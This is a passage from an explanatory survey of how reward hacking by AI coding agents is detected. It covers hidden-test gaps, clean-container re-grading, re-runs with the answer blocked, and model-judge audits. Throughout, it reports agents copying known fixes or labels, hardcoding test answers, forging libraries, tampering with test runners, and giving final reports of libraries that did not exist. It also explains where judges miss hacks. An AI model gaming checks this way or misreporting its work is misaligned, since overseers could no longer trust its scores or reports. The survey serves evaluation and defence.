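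The fairness condition does not remove this difficulty. SpecBench's reference solutions prove that a correct program has no gap, but an incorrect program written in good faith can still have one. Suppose every feature of a program works alone and any two features work together with probability 0.9. A hidden test that combines three features depends on three pairs. If the pairs fail independently, the test passes with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so the program would have a gap of 27 points without any shortcut. A test that combines five features depends on ten pairs, and its pass rate falls to 35%.

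### Other causes of a gap

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, also warns against reading a raw gap between visible and hidden scores as overfitting, because the hidden cases may be harder, the scoring may differ, or the results may be noisy. Where possible, it compares the agents' gap with that of a fixed reference design on the same two sets of cases. On a task about multistorey concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

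The same control would change nothing in SpecBench, because its reference solutions score 100% on both suites. The control is more useful for tasks with no perfect answer, where even a good design may do worse on the hidden cases than on the visible ones.

An earlier study by the SpecBench team, appended to their paper, shows how a hidden test that measures something different from the visible one can inflate the count of reward hacking. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast each program ran alone, and the hidden score measured the training speed of a whole model that used it. The team counted 73.8% of cases as reward hacking because the program became faster but training did not, or because the hidden evaluation failed. However, if a program takes up little of the training time, even a large, genuine speedup barely affects the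 total.

A large gap can also come from a single part of the score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports five runs on Quran recitation data in which the researchers told the agents that a held-out set existed and that memorising the training rows would not help. All five runs had more errors on the held-out set. Four of the gaps were between 0.036 and 0.079. The fifth was 0.543, and 0.5 of that came from one component that scored errors in abstaining.

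Large gaps tend to accompany shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted in them, runs that a model judge labelled as reward hacking had a larger median gap than the others. But most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The judge had also seen the held-out scores, so the difference in gaps partly reflects how it assigned the labels. Zhao and colleagues themselves cite EvilGenie, a benchmark on which model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

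The alternative is to look for signs in the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists branches that depend on test names, sample inputs or expected strings as evidence of overfitting to visible tests. Some cases are still debatable. In one of its examples, an agent working on Carbon, a date-handling library, added a branch after noticing which settings the visible tests used and what result they expected. The paper warns that the patch may not work in other cases, but programmers also normally use tests to learn what the developers want.

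### Why weaker models have larger gaps

Zhao and colleagues found that models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores on SpecBench. The weaker models scored nearly the same as stronger ones on the visible tests, so the larger gaps came almost entirely from lower scores on the hidden tests.

Weaker models may have larger gaps between visible and hidden scores because they hack more, in which case better models should largely cure the problem. The same result would also be expected if no model took shortcuts. In the invented example, lowering the chance that two features work together from 0.9 to 0.7 widens the gap from 27 to 66 points while the visible score stays at 100%. Weaker models can still reach a high visible score because the visible tests show which failures to repair, but they get no such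 help with the hidden tests. The visible score then overstates the program's quality, a form of overfitting that can happen without any attempt to cheat.

The team's manual inspection supports this explanation. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more feature isolation, while deliberate exploits were rare overall. The distinction matters in practice because telling a model not to cheat would not help if it cannot make the parts of a database work together.

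### Pressure to improve a public score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a different setting, in which agents build machine-learning models while a user keeps asking for a better result. The visible check is a set of evaluation examples whose labels (correct answers) are in the agent's workspace, and the hidden check is a second set that remains private. An agent can raise its public score to 100% by copying the labels, but this doesn't improve its private score.

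In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each attempted a task based on census data five times. All ten runs reached a public score of 100%, but private accuracy averaged about 81%. The researchers then ran 13 agents three times on each of 34 tasks, for a total of 1,326 runs. GPT-5.4 judged whether each run involved exploitation from its code, rather than from the gap between public and private scores. It found exploitation in 403 runs, about 30%, according to the abstract and results (the conclusion gives 462). On a sample checked by people, the judge agreed with the majority in 92.1% of cases. It missed 15 exploits and wrongly flagged 2, so the true figure may be higher.

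Stronger agents exploited the labels more often. The rank correlation between an agent's private performance and its exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is based on only 13 models from four families, and the Llama and DeepSeek models, which rarely exploited the labels, were also older than the rest. Still, if the gaps in SpecBench measured willingness to cheat, they would suggest the opposite, that stronger agents cheat less.

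The two results are compatible if they measure different things. SpecBench's gap mostly reflects an inability to build a coherent system, which better models overcome. Chen and colleagues measured the use of an easy shortcut under pressure, which a capable agent may find more quickly. The settings also differ in how easy they make cheating, since an agent that has the answers in a file doesn't have to work out how to cheat.

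The families also used the answers differently. GPT models mostly copied the labels into their predictions, while Claude models more often trained on them. Training on the labels is less direct, and Claude runs were more likely to reach the round limit without a perfect score.

The wording of the prompts strongly affected exploitation. On three tasks, four agents first exploited the labels after an average of 19.67 rounds when requests were mild and 4.08 when they were insistent. Openly abusive requests did not speed this up further. Explicitly banning the use of the labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced the exploitation rate from 100% to 8.3%, while a softer reminder to treat the labels as test data reduced it only to 75%. Each figure comes from 12 runs, so 8.3% represents one run.

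Two runs from this study show that the size of a gap does not reliably indicate its cause. On a Russian text normalisation task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers but still scored 0.97 on the private set. On a task that involved recognising old Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 also copied the answers and scored zero. The table compares their scores with those of three programs that Zhao and colleagues examined. The last two rows show accuracy and F1 scores from Chen and colleagues as percentages.

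| Product | Visible | Hidden | Gap in points | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler by Codex | 97% | 0% | 97 | Stored test answers |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features that did not work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Invalid programs accepted |
| Russian text normalisation | 100% | 97% | 3 | Copied labels |
| Japanese character recognition | 100% | 0% | 100 | Copied labels |

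No cut-off on the size of the gap would separate the shortcuts from the honest failures. The Russian task had the smallest gap because ordinary methods already scored 97%, so the shortcut could add only 3 points. A small gap may also mean that a program fails both suites. Some compilers in SpecBench had no gap because they did not work at all.

### A library that the tests never reached

Hidden tests can also miss a failure completely. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table, written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The agents were GitHub's Copilot running Claude Opus 4.7 and Copilot running GPT-5.5. The existing table's behaviour served as the specification for the new one.

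The check consisted of 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. A library cannot run by itself, so the tests used a small demo application that was supposed to call it. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests as often as it liked. It saw each test's name and whether the test passed, but not the test's code. In the other six runs, the researchers ran the tests only afterwards.

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, the agents used the tests and passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran them and passed 161.

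Ma and colleagues then examined whether the demo actually used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table by keyboard. In 7 of the 11 high-scoring runs, the demo contained its own version of at least one function, and the library's version was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library.

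To confirm the finding, the researchers disabled functions in the library and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, which showed that the demo did not depend on the library. When they made the same change to a Claude library with an identical score, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

The instructions asked for reusable components and warned against a monolithic demo. In half of the runs with access, they also described the tests as a development aid rather than the goal. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library with and without this extra instruction. Claude did so in two of the three runs without it and in none of the runs with it.

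This fits the broader definition of a shortcut, since the agents earned the score without delivering what the task asked for. Ma and colleagues do not call it reward hacking, because the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed them all. It is less clear whether the agents understood what they were doing. One planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests a deliberate choice. But in final reports, agents described complete libraries that did not exist, and the researchers think they may not have noticed the discrepancy.

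More hidden tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because they would have used the same demo. The visible and hidden scores could both have been perfect. A separate application that calls the library directly would have been a better second verifier. Ma and colleagues wrote such applications for the six runs without access, whose agents had supplied no demo, but did not use them to re-grade the high-scoring runs.

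## Grading on a clean machine, and running again with the answer out of reach

Stronger and hidden tests check the code that an agent submits. They give a false result if the agent has altered the machine they run on, and a correct fix passes even if the agent copied it. To detect tampering, researchers re-grade the patch by running the same tests on a fresh machine. To learn how much the agent depended on copying, they run the agent again without access to the answer.

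### Tampering outside the patch

Many benchmarks run the verifier in the container where the agent has just finished working. This is convenient because the right software is already installed and the agent's changes are in place. But besides the project's source code, test results depend on the programs that run the tests, the installed libraries and the files left over from earlier runs, and the agent may have changed any of these.

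*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that a scripted agent could receive full marks on SWE-bench Pro without changing the source code. The agent tampered with one of the programs that run the tests. The original verifier restored the test files before running them, but it did not restore those programs.

V2 is Scale AI and Reflection AI's revision of the benchmark, which Scale AI originally released. It saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the task's container and runs the unchanged verifier there. Anything the agent did outside the patch is lost. When the two grades disagree, V2 grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean grades, which reduces the influence of flaky tests.

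Grading in a clean container exposed several forged dependencies. V2 cuts off the internet while the agent works, so the agent cannot download extra libraries. Gemini 3.8 Flash got around this on three tasks by faking a library's records or altering the shared store of downloaded libraries. Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an open model, each forged a version of a library. All of these rollouts passed in the agent's own container but failed in the clean one because the forged files were not part of the patch.

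Such a failure shows that the patch does not work on its own, but not that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Programmers also build stand-ins for missing libraries so they can compile and test the rest of their code. The effect on scores was small, since three tasks out of 642 are worth about half a percentage point.

Dan and colleagues acknowledge that grading in a clean container cannot catch an imitation library that the agent includes in its patch, because the library enters the container with the patch. They therefore search patches for warning signs, such as a setting that redirects a dependency to a folder in the patch, or a large new directory that resembles someone else's library.

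A benchmark can also leave some files out of the patch. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon does this in its training system. The system grades each patch in a separate container and drops any changes to the test configuration, because an earlier agent had used a configuration file to bypass the tests.

The grading machine also needs protection. Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated program on Amazon's cluster could run commands inside the agents' containers. They note that the same access to a grading container could change a reward. The system now requires a separate access token for each container.

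### Honest work and the choice of machine

Moving to a clean machine can also change the verdict on honest work. Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified under various conditions, and the verdicts on 15 of them varied. Eleven of those verdicts changed when the grading machine had no internet access. An agent that submitted the developers' exact fix could therefore fail because of the machine. V2 turns network access back on for grading because 32 of its tasks download software during the tests.

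Amazon's system looks for such problems before training starts. It checks that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails. The system rejected two SWE-bench Verified tasks because an empty patch passed.

This check uses stored patches, so it cannot reveal faults in how the system extracts a patch from an agent's container. In 165 of 640 gradings in a later trial, the task's container image already contained edits that conflicted with the agent's patch, and the grader had to undo them before the patch would apply. Otherwise, the agents would have scored zero in those cases regardless of the quality of their code.

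A running system is harder to move to a fresh machine than a patch. In Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, a separate verifier receives only the files copied to it, so not running processes, according to the documentation. If the task is to set up a working server, the benchmark must either grade the server on the machine where the agent built it or have the agent save enough files to rebuild it.

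Grading in the agent's own container can be unfair too. On some tasks, an agent left behind compiled files that made the verifier test the old code instead of the new. In another experiment, Dan and colleagues ran three models under several scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and graded the results in the agents' own containers. Thirteen attempts failed because the agent had rebuilt a component with one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and the grader used another. A fresh container would probably have prevented both kinds of failure, since a patch doesn't usually include compiled files or rebuilt components.

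It would not have prevented the largest group of unfair failures. In 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open model, the old verifier could not install the hidden tests. One of the tasks came from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Every correct solution had to update a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also changed. The changes conflicted, so the verifier recorded a failure without testing the code.

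The agent's edit was part of its patch, so it would have caused the same clash on a fresh machine. Before installing the hidden tests, the repaired verifier restores every file they need to change, and no runs failed this way afterwards.

### Repairing the tasks as well as the verifier

These faults were part of a wider problem with SWE-bench Pro. An OpenAI audit had judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. In 247 of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks, the main fault was in the verifier or the container. In another 141, the hidden tests required something the instructions never stated, like the password conversion in the Django task.

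One such task asked agents to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the instructions and left the test unchanged. If a test checked an incidental detail of the reference patch, they discarded the task, because stating the detail would have given away the solution.

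They also obtained independent solutions, which the SWE-ABS tests were never checked against. After engineers corrected a task's instructions, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text. The correction went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

With the internet cut off and clean grading, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Some of the improvement over older scores came from the repaired verifier and some from the repaired instructions, which can help only when agents run the tasks again. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that every agent they had tried on the old version had failed. After the repair, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18.

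### Taking the answer away

Grading on a clean machine does not prevent or detect copied fixes. An agent with internet access may find the developers' fix on GitHub, where most of these projects publish their code. The agent may also find the fix in the version history, if the benchmark's designers left later changes in the copy they supplied.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes one way to block both sources. Before the agent starts, the benchmark replaces the version history with a single entry and blocks GitHub's main addresses. It restores the real history only for grading. CAIS warns that these measures may be incomplete, since more powerful models could find other ways around the task.

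Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, combined such a re-run with an audit of the original trajectories. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports the results for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. Another model reviewed Opus's 731 trajectories on SWE-bench Pro without being shown which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving the known fix rather than working it out. In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the version history.

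Cursor then ran the agent again with a blank history and access only to package registries, the online services from which programmers install libraries. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

### Using a shortcut and needing one

Opus could apparently have solved most of the tasks for which it looked up the answer. It passed about 637 of the 731 tasks (87.1%) in the first run, and by the auditor's count it had retrieved the fix for about 401 of these (63%). If it had been unable to solve any of the 401 without help, its score would have dropped to about 32%. Its score actually fell by 14.1 points, which is equivalent to about 103 tasks, or 16% of those it had passed.

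Dan and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier stage of their repairs. An unnamed leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114 (32%).

The 32% isn't directly comparable to Cursor's 16% because the two have different denominators. Dan and colleagues counted losses only among tasks with a copied solution, while the 16% is a share of all of Opus's passes, including those it earned by itself. Dividing Opus's loss by the 401 passes with a retrieved fix gives about 26%, much closer to the V2 figure.

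*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for three open models. The NVIDIA researchers ran each model three times, both with and without internet access, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. A panel of three model judges looked for shortcuts in the trajectories. The table combines their results with Jain's. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

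| Agent | Score with internet | Score with restricted or no internet | Passes that used a shortcut | Net loss as a share of all passes | Net loss as a share of shortcut passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max (Jain) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 63% | 16% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Ludwig and colleagues) | 80.6% | 71.2% | 44% | 12% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Ludwig and colleagues) | 87.7% | 75.1% | 73% | 14% | 20% |
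| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Ludwig and colleagues) | 89.6% | 76.9% | 80% | 14% | 18% |

Every agent used shortcuts in several times as many passes as it lost without them. Qwen used them in almost twice as large a share of its passes as DeepSeek did, but lost only a slightly larger share. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent copies.

This weakens Jain's conclusion that reward hacking is far more common in newer models. Jain's evidence is that Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than 1 point on each benchmark in the stricter environment. But a model can look up many fixes and still lose no points if it could have solved those tasks anyway. Showing that Opus 4.6 copied less would require an audit of its trajectories. Rogero (2026) reviewed several studies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* and found mixed evidence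 on whether more capable models hack more.

Jain's figures do support the narrower claim that access to known fixes exaggerates progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max beat Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the ordinary environment but by 6.0 in the strict one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared.

The score from the re-run is the one to use for estimating how many bugs an agent can fix alone. In training, whether the agent used the shortcut matters more, because the reward reinforces copying even when the agent could have written the fix.

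### Chance and the choice of tasks

Some results would change in a re-run even if the environment were identical. If Cursor ran each task once in each environment, the standard error of the 14.1-point difference would be about 2 points, so chance cannot explain it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks, the same calculation gives a standard error of more than 3 points for a model that solves about three-quarters of them. GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.4 points there, depending on its effort setting. The actual standard errors are smaller than these estimates because both environments used the same tasks, and repeated runs would reduce them further, but Jain gives no error margins.

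Chance has to be accounted for differently in the 114 lost tasks of the V2 case, because Dan and colleagues followed up only tasks that the model had passed, so chance could only turn passes into failures. Their comparison of scaffolds gives a rough idea of how often that happens. Among the tasks that GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, another open model, solved under one scaffold, between 1% and 3.4% failed under another. For Inkling, the figure reached 11%. These rates include the effect of the scaffold as well as chance, and even 11% would account for only about 39 of the 114 losses.

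Counting the results that changed in each direction is more informative than reporting only the net loss. Dan and colleagues cite another revision of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Taking away an answer should not help an agent solve a task, so the 15 new passes give some idea of how many results changed for other reasons.

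### Useful tools that disappear with the answer

Programmers use the internet to read documentation, install libraries and look up error messages, as well as to copy fixes. If an agent can't do any of these, its score may fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

Benchmarks differ in how much internet access they block. CAIS blocked only GitHub. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents replace insecure libraries, also blocks sites that mirror GitHub's files, but it leaves package registries and most documentation open because an agent could hardly update a library without them. Cursor allowed only registries, and V2 allows a connection only to the model. A looser block lets the agent use more of its ordinary tools but leaves more places to find the fix. Even a registry may carry a later release of the project that the agent is supposed to repair.

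Ludwig and colleagues also changed the instructions, to separate the effect of losing tools from the effect of losing access to answers. The standard prompt neither allowed nor prohibited looking for existing solutions. A second prompt told agents to write their own solution, banned outside or remembered fixes, and warned that any violation would void the result. If ordinary internet use were important, agents that followed the second prompt should still have done worse without a connection. On SWE-bench Multilingual, removing the connection under the second prompt lowered the scores of DeepSeek and GLM by 0.3 points each and raised Qwen's by 2.1. Under the standard prompt, removing it had lowered the three models' scores by 9.4 to 12.7 points.

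So on this benchmark, little of the drop came from losing legitimate tools. Banning outside solutions in the prompt and cutting the internet connection gave nearly the same estimate of what the agents could do without the shortcut. With the internet available but outside solutions banned, the models scored 73.4%, 75.3% and 76.9%. With the standard prompt and no internet, they scored 71.2%, 75.1% and 76.9%.

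On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks, cutting internet access under the standard prompt lowered scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points. But GLM scored 5 points higher without internet than with it under the stricter prompt, even though the judges found no successful shortcut in either case. Differences of a few points on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about shortcuts.

### Prompts, memory and unfair tests

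The same experiment shows that the prompt strongly affects the use of shortcuts. With the internet available on SWE-bench Multilingual, the stricter instructions reduced the share of rollouts with an attempted shortcut from 60.7–90.1% to 9.8–14.2%. Jain found that attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor's figures for Opus, 63% and 14.1 points, would therefore probably change under different instructions. Dan and colleagues found that Opus 5, a later model, contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs with the network open, but their scaffold, instructions and tasks may all have differed from Cursor's.

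Blocking the internet also does not stop agents from recalling fixes they saw in training. The fixes were public before the developers trained the models, and Dan and colleagues note that their rules prevent retrieval during the task but not memorisation during training. When Ludwig and colleagues cut the connection, the share of rollouts in which the judges found successful use of remembered code rose from 16.0% to 25.2% for DeepSeek, from 13.1% to 23.4% for GLM and from 20.7% to 33.9% for Qwen. If agents recalled fixes when they could no longer look them up, the drop in score understates how much they depended on known answers.

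These figures are less reliable than those for internet searches, since the judges had to infer from an agent's reasoning whether it was remembering code or working it out. For Qwen without internet under the standard prompt, the panel and the human reviewers agreed in 70% of cases on whether a shortcut had succeeded, compared with 93% when the internet was available. An agent forbidden to use its memory might also keep using it but stop mentioning it.

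Unfair tests can make a shortcut look more necessary than it was. Suppose a hidden test requires a detail that the instructions leave out, as happened with the name of the Mac application. An agent that copies the developers' fix gets the detail right by accident. When it is run again without access to the fix, it may solve the stated problem correctly and still fail the test, which would look like a lack of ability.

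Part of the 14.1 points that Opus lost probably reflects faults in the benchmark. In the original SWE-bench Pro, 141 tasks had unstated requirements. They make up 19% of the benchmark, which is more than the share Opus lost, but honest solutions would have passed some of them, and nobody has reported how many of them Opus lost. Repeating Cursor's comparison on the repaired V2 tasks would help show how much of the drop came from these faults.

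### Cursor's interest in the result

Cursor sells its own model, Composer 2.5, so it competes with the companies whose models it tested. Jain's post also recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. A finding that public benchmarks are unreliable supports that recommendation.

The results are unfavorable to Cursor's own model, Composer, which lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study. Its deficit to Opus grew from 12.4 points to 19.0 in the strict environment. Jain says this is one reason Cursor does not treat Composer's ordinary score as reliable. The 63% figure depends on Cursor's own auditing model, and the post does not report how often human reviewers agreed with it. The V2 case and the NVIDIA study do not depend on Cursor's data, and both also found that agents could solve most of the copied tasks without the copied fix.

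### Attempts that do not affect the score

An agent can also look for the answer, fail to find it and then solve the task honestly or not at all. Neither re-grading nor a re-run will reveal the failed search. On SWE-bench Multilingual under the standard prompt, cutting the internet connection hardly changed how often agents tried a shortcut, with attempts in 58.7% to 91.0% of rollouts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, also saw attempts by nearly every model on tasks with no answer to find, so a gap of zero does not rule out attempts. On DeepSWE without internet, GLM-5.3-Flash tried a shortcut in 56.6% of its rollouts under the standard prompt and never succeeded.

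## Judges that read the trajectory, and human reviewers

A human or language-model reviewer can read the trajectory to find copied fixes and failed searches for an answer, which tests miss. The reviewer can also reject work for reasons that no test covers, such as code too untidy to maintain. But the verdict then depends on what the reviewer sees, how the instructions define cheating and how often the reviewer is wrong.

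### What a model judge sees

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had too many logs for people to read, so it built a model judge to search them for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the judge's prompt, which contains a rubric, the full transcript with the agent's commands and their output, the original score, and the intended solution, such as the reference patch. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and includes a general category for other cheating.

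For each category that applies, the judge returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. A separate flag marks cases where cheating led directly to a pass, and a re-grade would overturn only those passes. Three different models review each transcript, and CAISI reports a detection when their average confidence is at least 5.

CAISI's judges know the original verdict, whereas Cursor's auditor did not. Hiding the verdict keeps a judge from assuming that a patch must be sound because it passed. But CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the judges had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether the agent had succeeded. They also mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones, especially in security puzzles, where the answer is a string that the puzzle's author may have hidden almost anywhere. They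 became much more reliable once they could see the intended solution.

The rubric also has to define cheating. CAISI's *Background* defines it by the evaluator's intent, so an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule or realising it did anything wrong. This definition suits re-grading, which checks whether the score is valid, but a flag from a judge that uses it is not evidence of dishonesty. Some of CAISI's older prompts left out rules that its rubric later applied. After CAISI rewrote those prompts, its judges raised fewer false alarms.

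CAISI repeatedly checked the judges against human reviewers. It started with oversensitive judges that might, for example, flag every internet search, then read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the rubric. It kept the human labels to test later versions, and it treated disagreement among the three models as a sign that a rule was unclear. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that several of these practices went into a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators. This process removes false alarms better than it finds missed cases, because people mostly read what a judge has already flagged.

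### Three detectors on the same solutions

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared a model judge with two simpler detectors. The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and made cheating easy. Each agent had ten minutes to work in a folder that held the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. It could read and change every file. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, and did not tell the agents.

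The hidden-test detector flagged solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The edit detector flagged any change to the test files. The model judge read the problem and the agent's final program, but not the trajectory or the tests. It classified the program as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A person then reviewed each case that a detector had flagged as possible reward hacking.

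Gabor and colleagues use "heuristic" to mean a program with some real method that works on many test cases but not in general, such as one that searches exhaustively on small inputs and prints 0 on large ones. They regard heuristics as undesirable but reserve the term "reward hacking" for hardcoded answers and tampering with the tests.

They ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers separately analysed nine problems whose tests contained errors or rejected valid answers. Claude Code's solutions to the other 145 problems divide as follows, with the published percentages converted to counts.

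| Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Hardcoded answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |

Only one of the six solutions that the hidden tests flagged (middle column) had hardcoded answers. Two were legitimate programs that ran too slowly. Three heuristics passed everything because the problem's test cases were poorly chosen. The hidden tests also missed two hardcoded solutions, because Claude had stored answers to only some of the visible cases and failed the rest. Across all three agents, hidden tests flagged nine solutions on these problems, and two of them were reward hacking.

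The edit detector mostly caught harmless behaviour. Gemini deleted the test script at least five times after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In one other case it removed the script's time limit before its last test run. The reviewers called this reward hacking, but the program was correct and also passed the original script, so a re-grade would not change its score.

The judge did better. On the solutions from Codex and Claude, GPT-5 missed no reward hacking on the 145 clear problems and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which had an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added very little to the judge, and dropped the tests when evaluating more models.

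This evidence is weaker than it sounds. According to the published percentages, Codex produced only one hardcoded solution on the clear problems and Claude only three. A judge that catches half of all hacks would catch all four about one time in 16. Apart from some spot checks, the researchers also assumed that solutions were honest if no detector had flagged them, so the judge's recorded errors would not include a hack that fooled every detector.

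### What the judge could not see

The nine problems with unfair tests show how a judge's verdict depends on the information it has. Agents hardcoded answers much more often on these problems, and Codex did so on four of the nine. On some of these problems, the expected output was so arbitrary that hardly any program could have passed without hardcoding it.

GPT-5 missed two hacks in this group, both on a problem with an incorrect test case. The agents had made their programs give the wrong answer that the test expected. The judge had not seen the tests, so the programs probably looked like honest mistakes. GPT-5 also raised false alarms over programs that calculated the right answer and then looked up how many decimal places each test required. The researchers did not count this as reward hacking, because the agent had solved the problem and was only guessing at the format.

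The definition of reward hacking matters more than these errors. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions as reward hacking, but 25.3% if heuristics count too. A better judge would not remove this difference, since it comes from the rubric. Counting heuristics would also affect the gap less than it seems to, because 24 of the 30 heuristics in the table failed the visible tests and earned nothing.

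Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models in one common scaffold, with GPT-5 as the only judge. They found no significant trend over time in reward hacking, although it declined across successive Anthropic reasoning models. They caution that better models may have less need to cheat on a fixed set of problems, and may still cheat on harder ones.

### False alarms when cheating is rare

A judge can classify most rollouts correctly and still get the total number of reward hacks badly wrong. Gabor and colleagues cite a study in which METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found reward hacking in 18 of GPT-5's 789 attempts at software and research tasks. METR's judge missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest attempts.

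If those error rates applied to all 789 attempts, the judge would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and also flag about 35 of the 771 honest attempts. Only 30% of its flags would be right, and counting every flag as a hack would give a rate of 6.3% instead of 2.3%. If people then checked every flag, they would remove the false alarms but not find the three missed hacks, so the estimate would be 1.9%.

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total without checking every flagged rollout. If *q* is the share of rollouts the judge flags, *f* its false-alarm rate and *m* its miss rate, the estimated share of cheating is (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *m*). For the figures above, this gives about 2.2%. But when cheating is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.6%, the estimate would drop to about 1%.

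False alarms matter much less when cheating is common. If 40% of rollouts were hacks, 92% of the same judge's flags would be correct, and it would flag 36% of rollouts, slightly below the true rate. Cursor's and NVIDIA's audits of copied fixes found frequent shortcuts, so false alarms are less of a problem for them than for a search for occasional tampering.

### Longer conversations and subtler hacks

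In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on full trajectories and found them much less reliable. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, with an average of 26 turns. Of these, 268 include a reward hack and 249 do not. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually and to avoid obvious hacks. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81%.

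The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. The detection rate here is a macro F1 score, although the paper sometimes misdescribes it as the share of hacks caught. F1 combines precision (how many of the judge's flags are right) with recall (how many of the real cases it flags), and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for hacked and honest trajectories. TRACE is divided about evenly between the two, so random guessing would score about 50%.

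Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.2 on single trajectories because it missed most of the hacks, although it never flagged an honest trajectory. Its score rose by 34 points when it read ten trajectories together. Deshpande and colleagues modelled these groups on a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at each task, so a training system would have such groups available. Judges also identified the type of hack better when most trajectories in the group were honest, probably because the hacked ones stood out.

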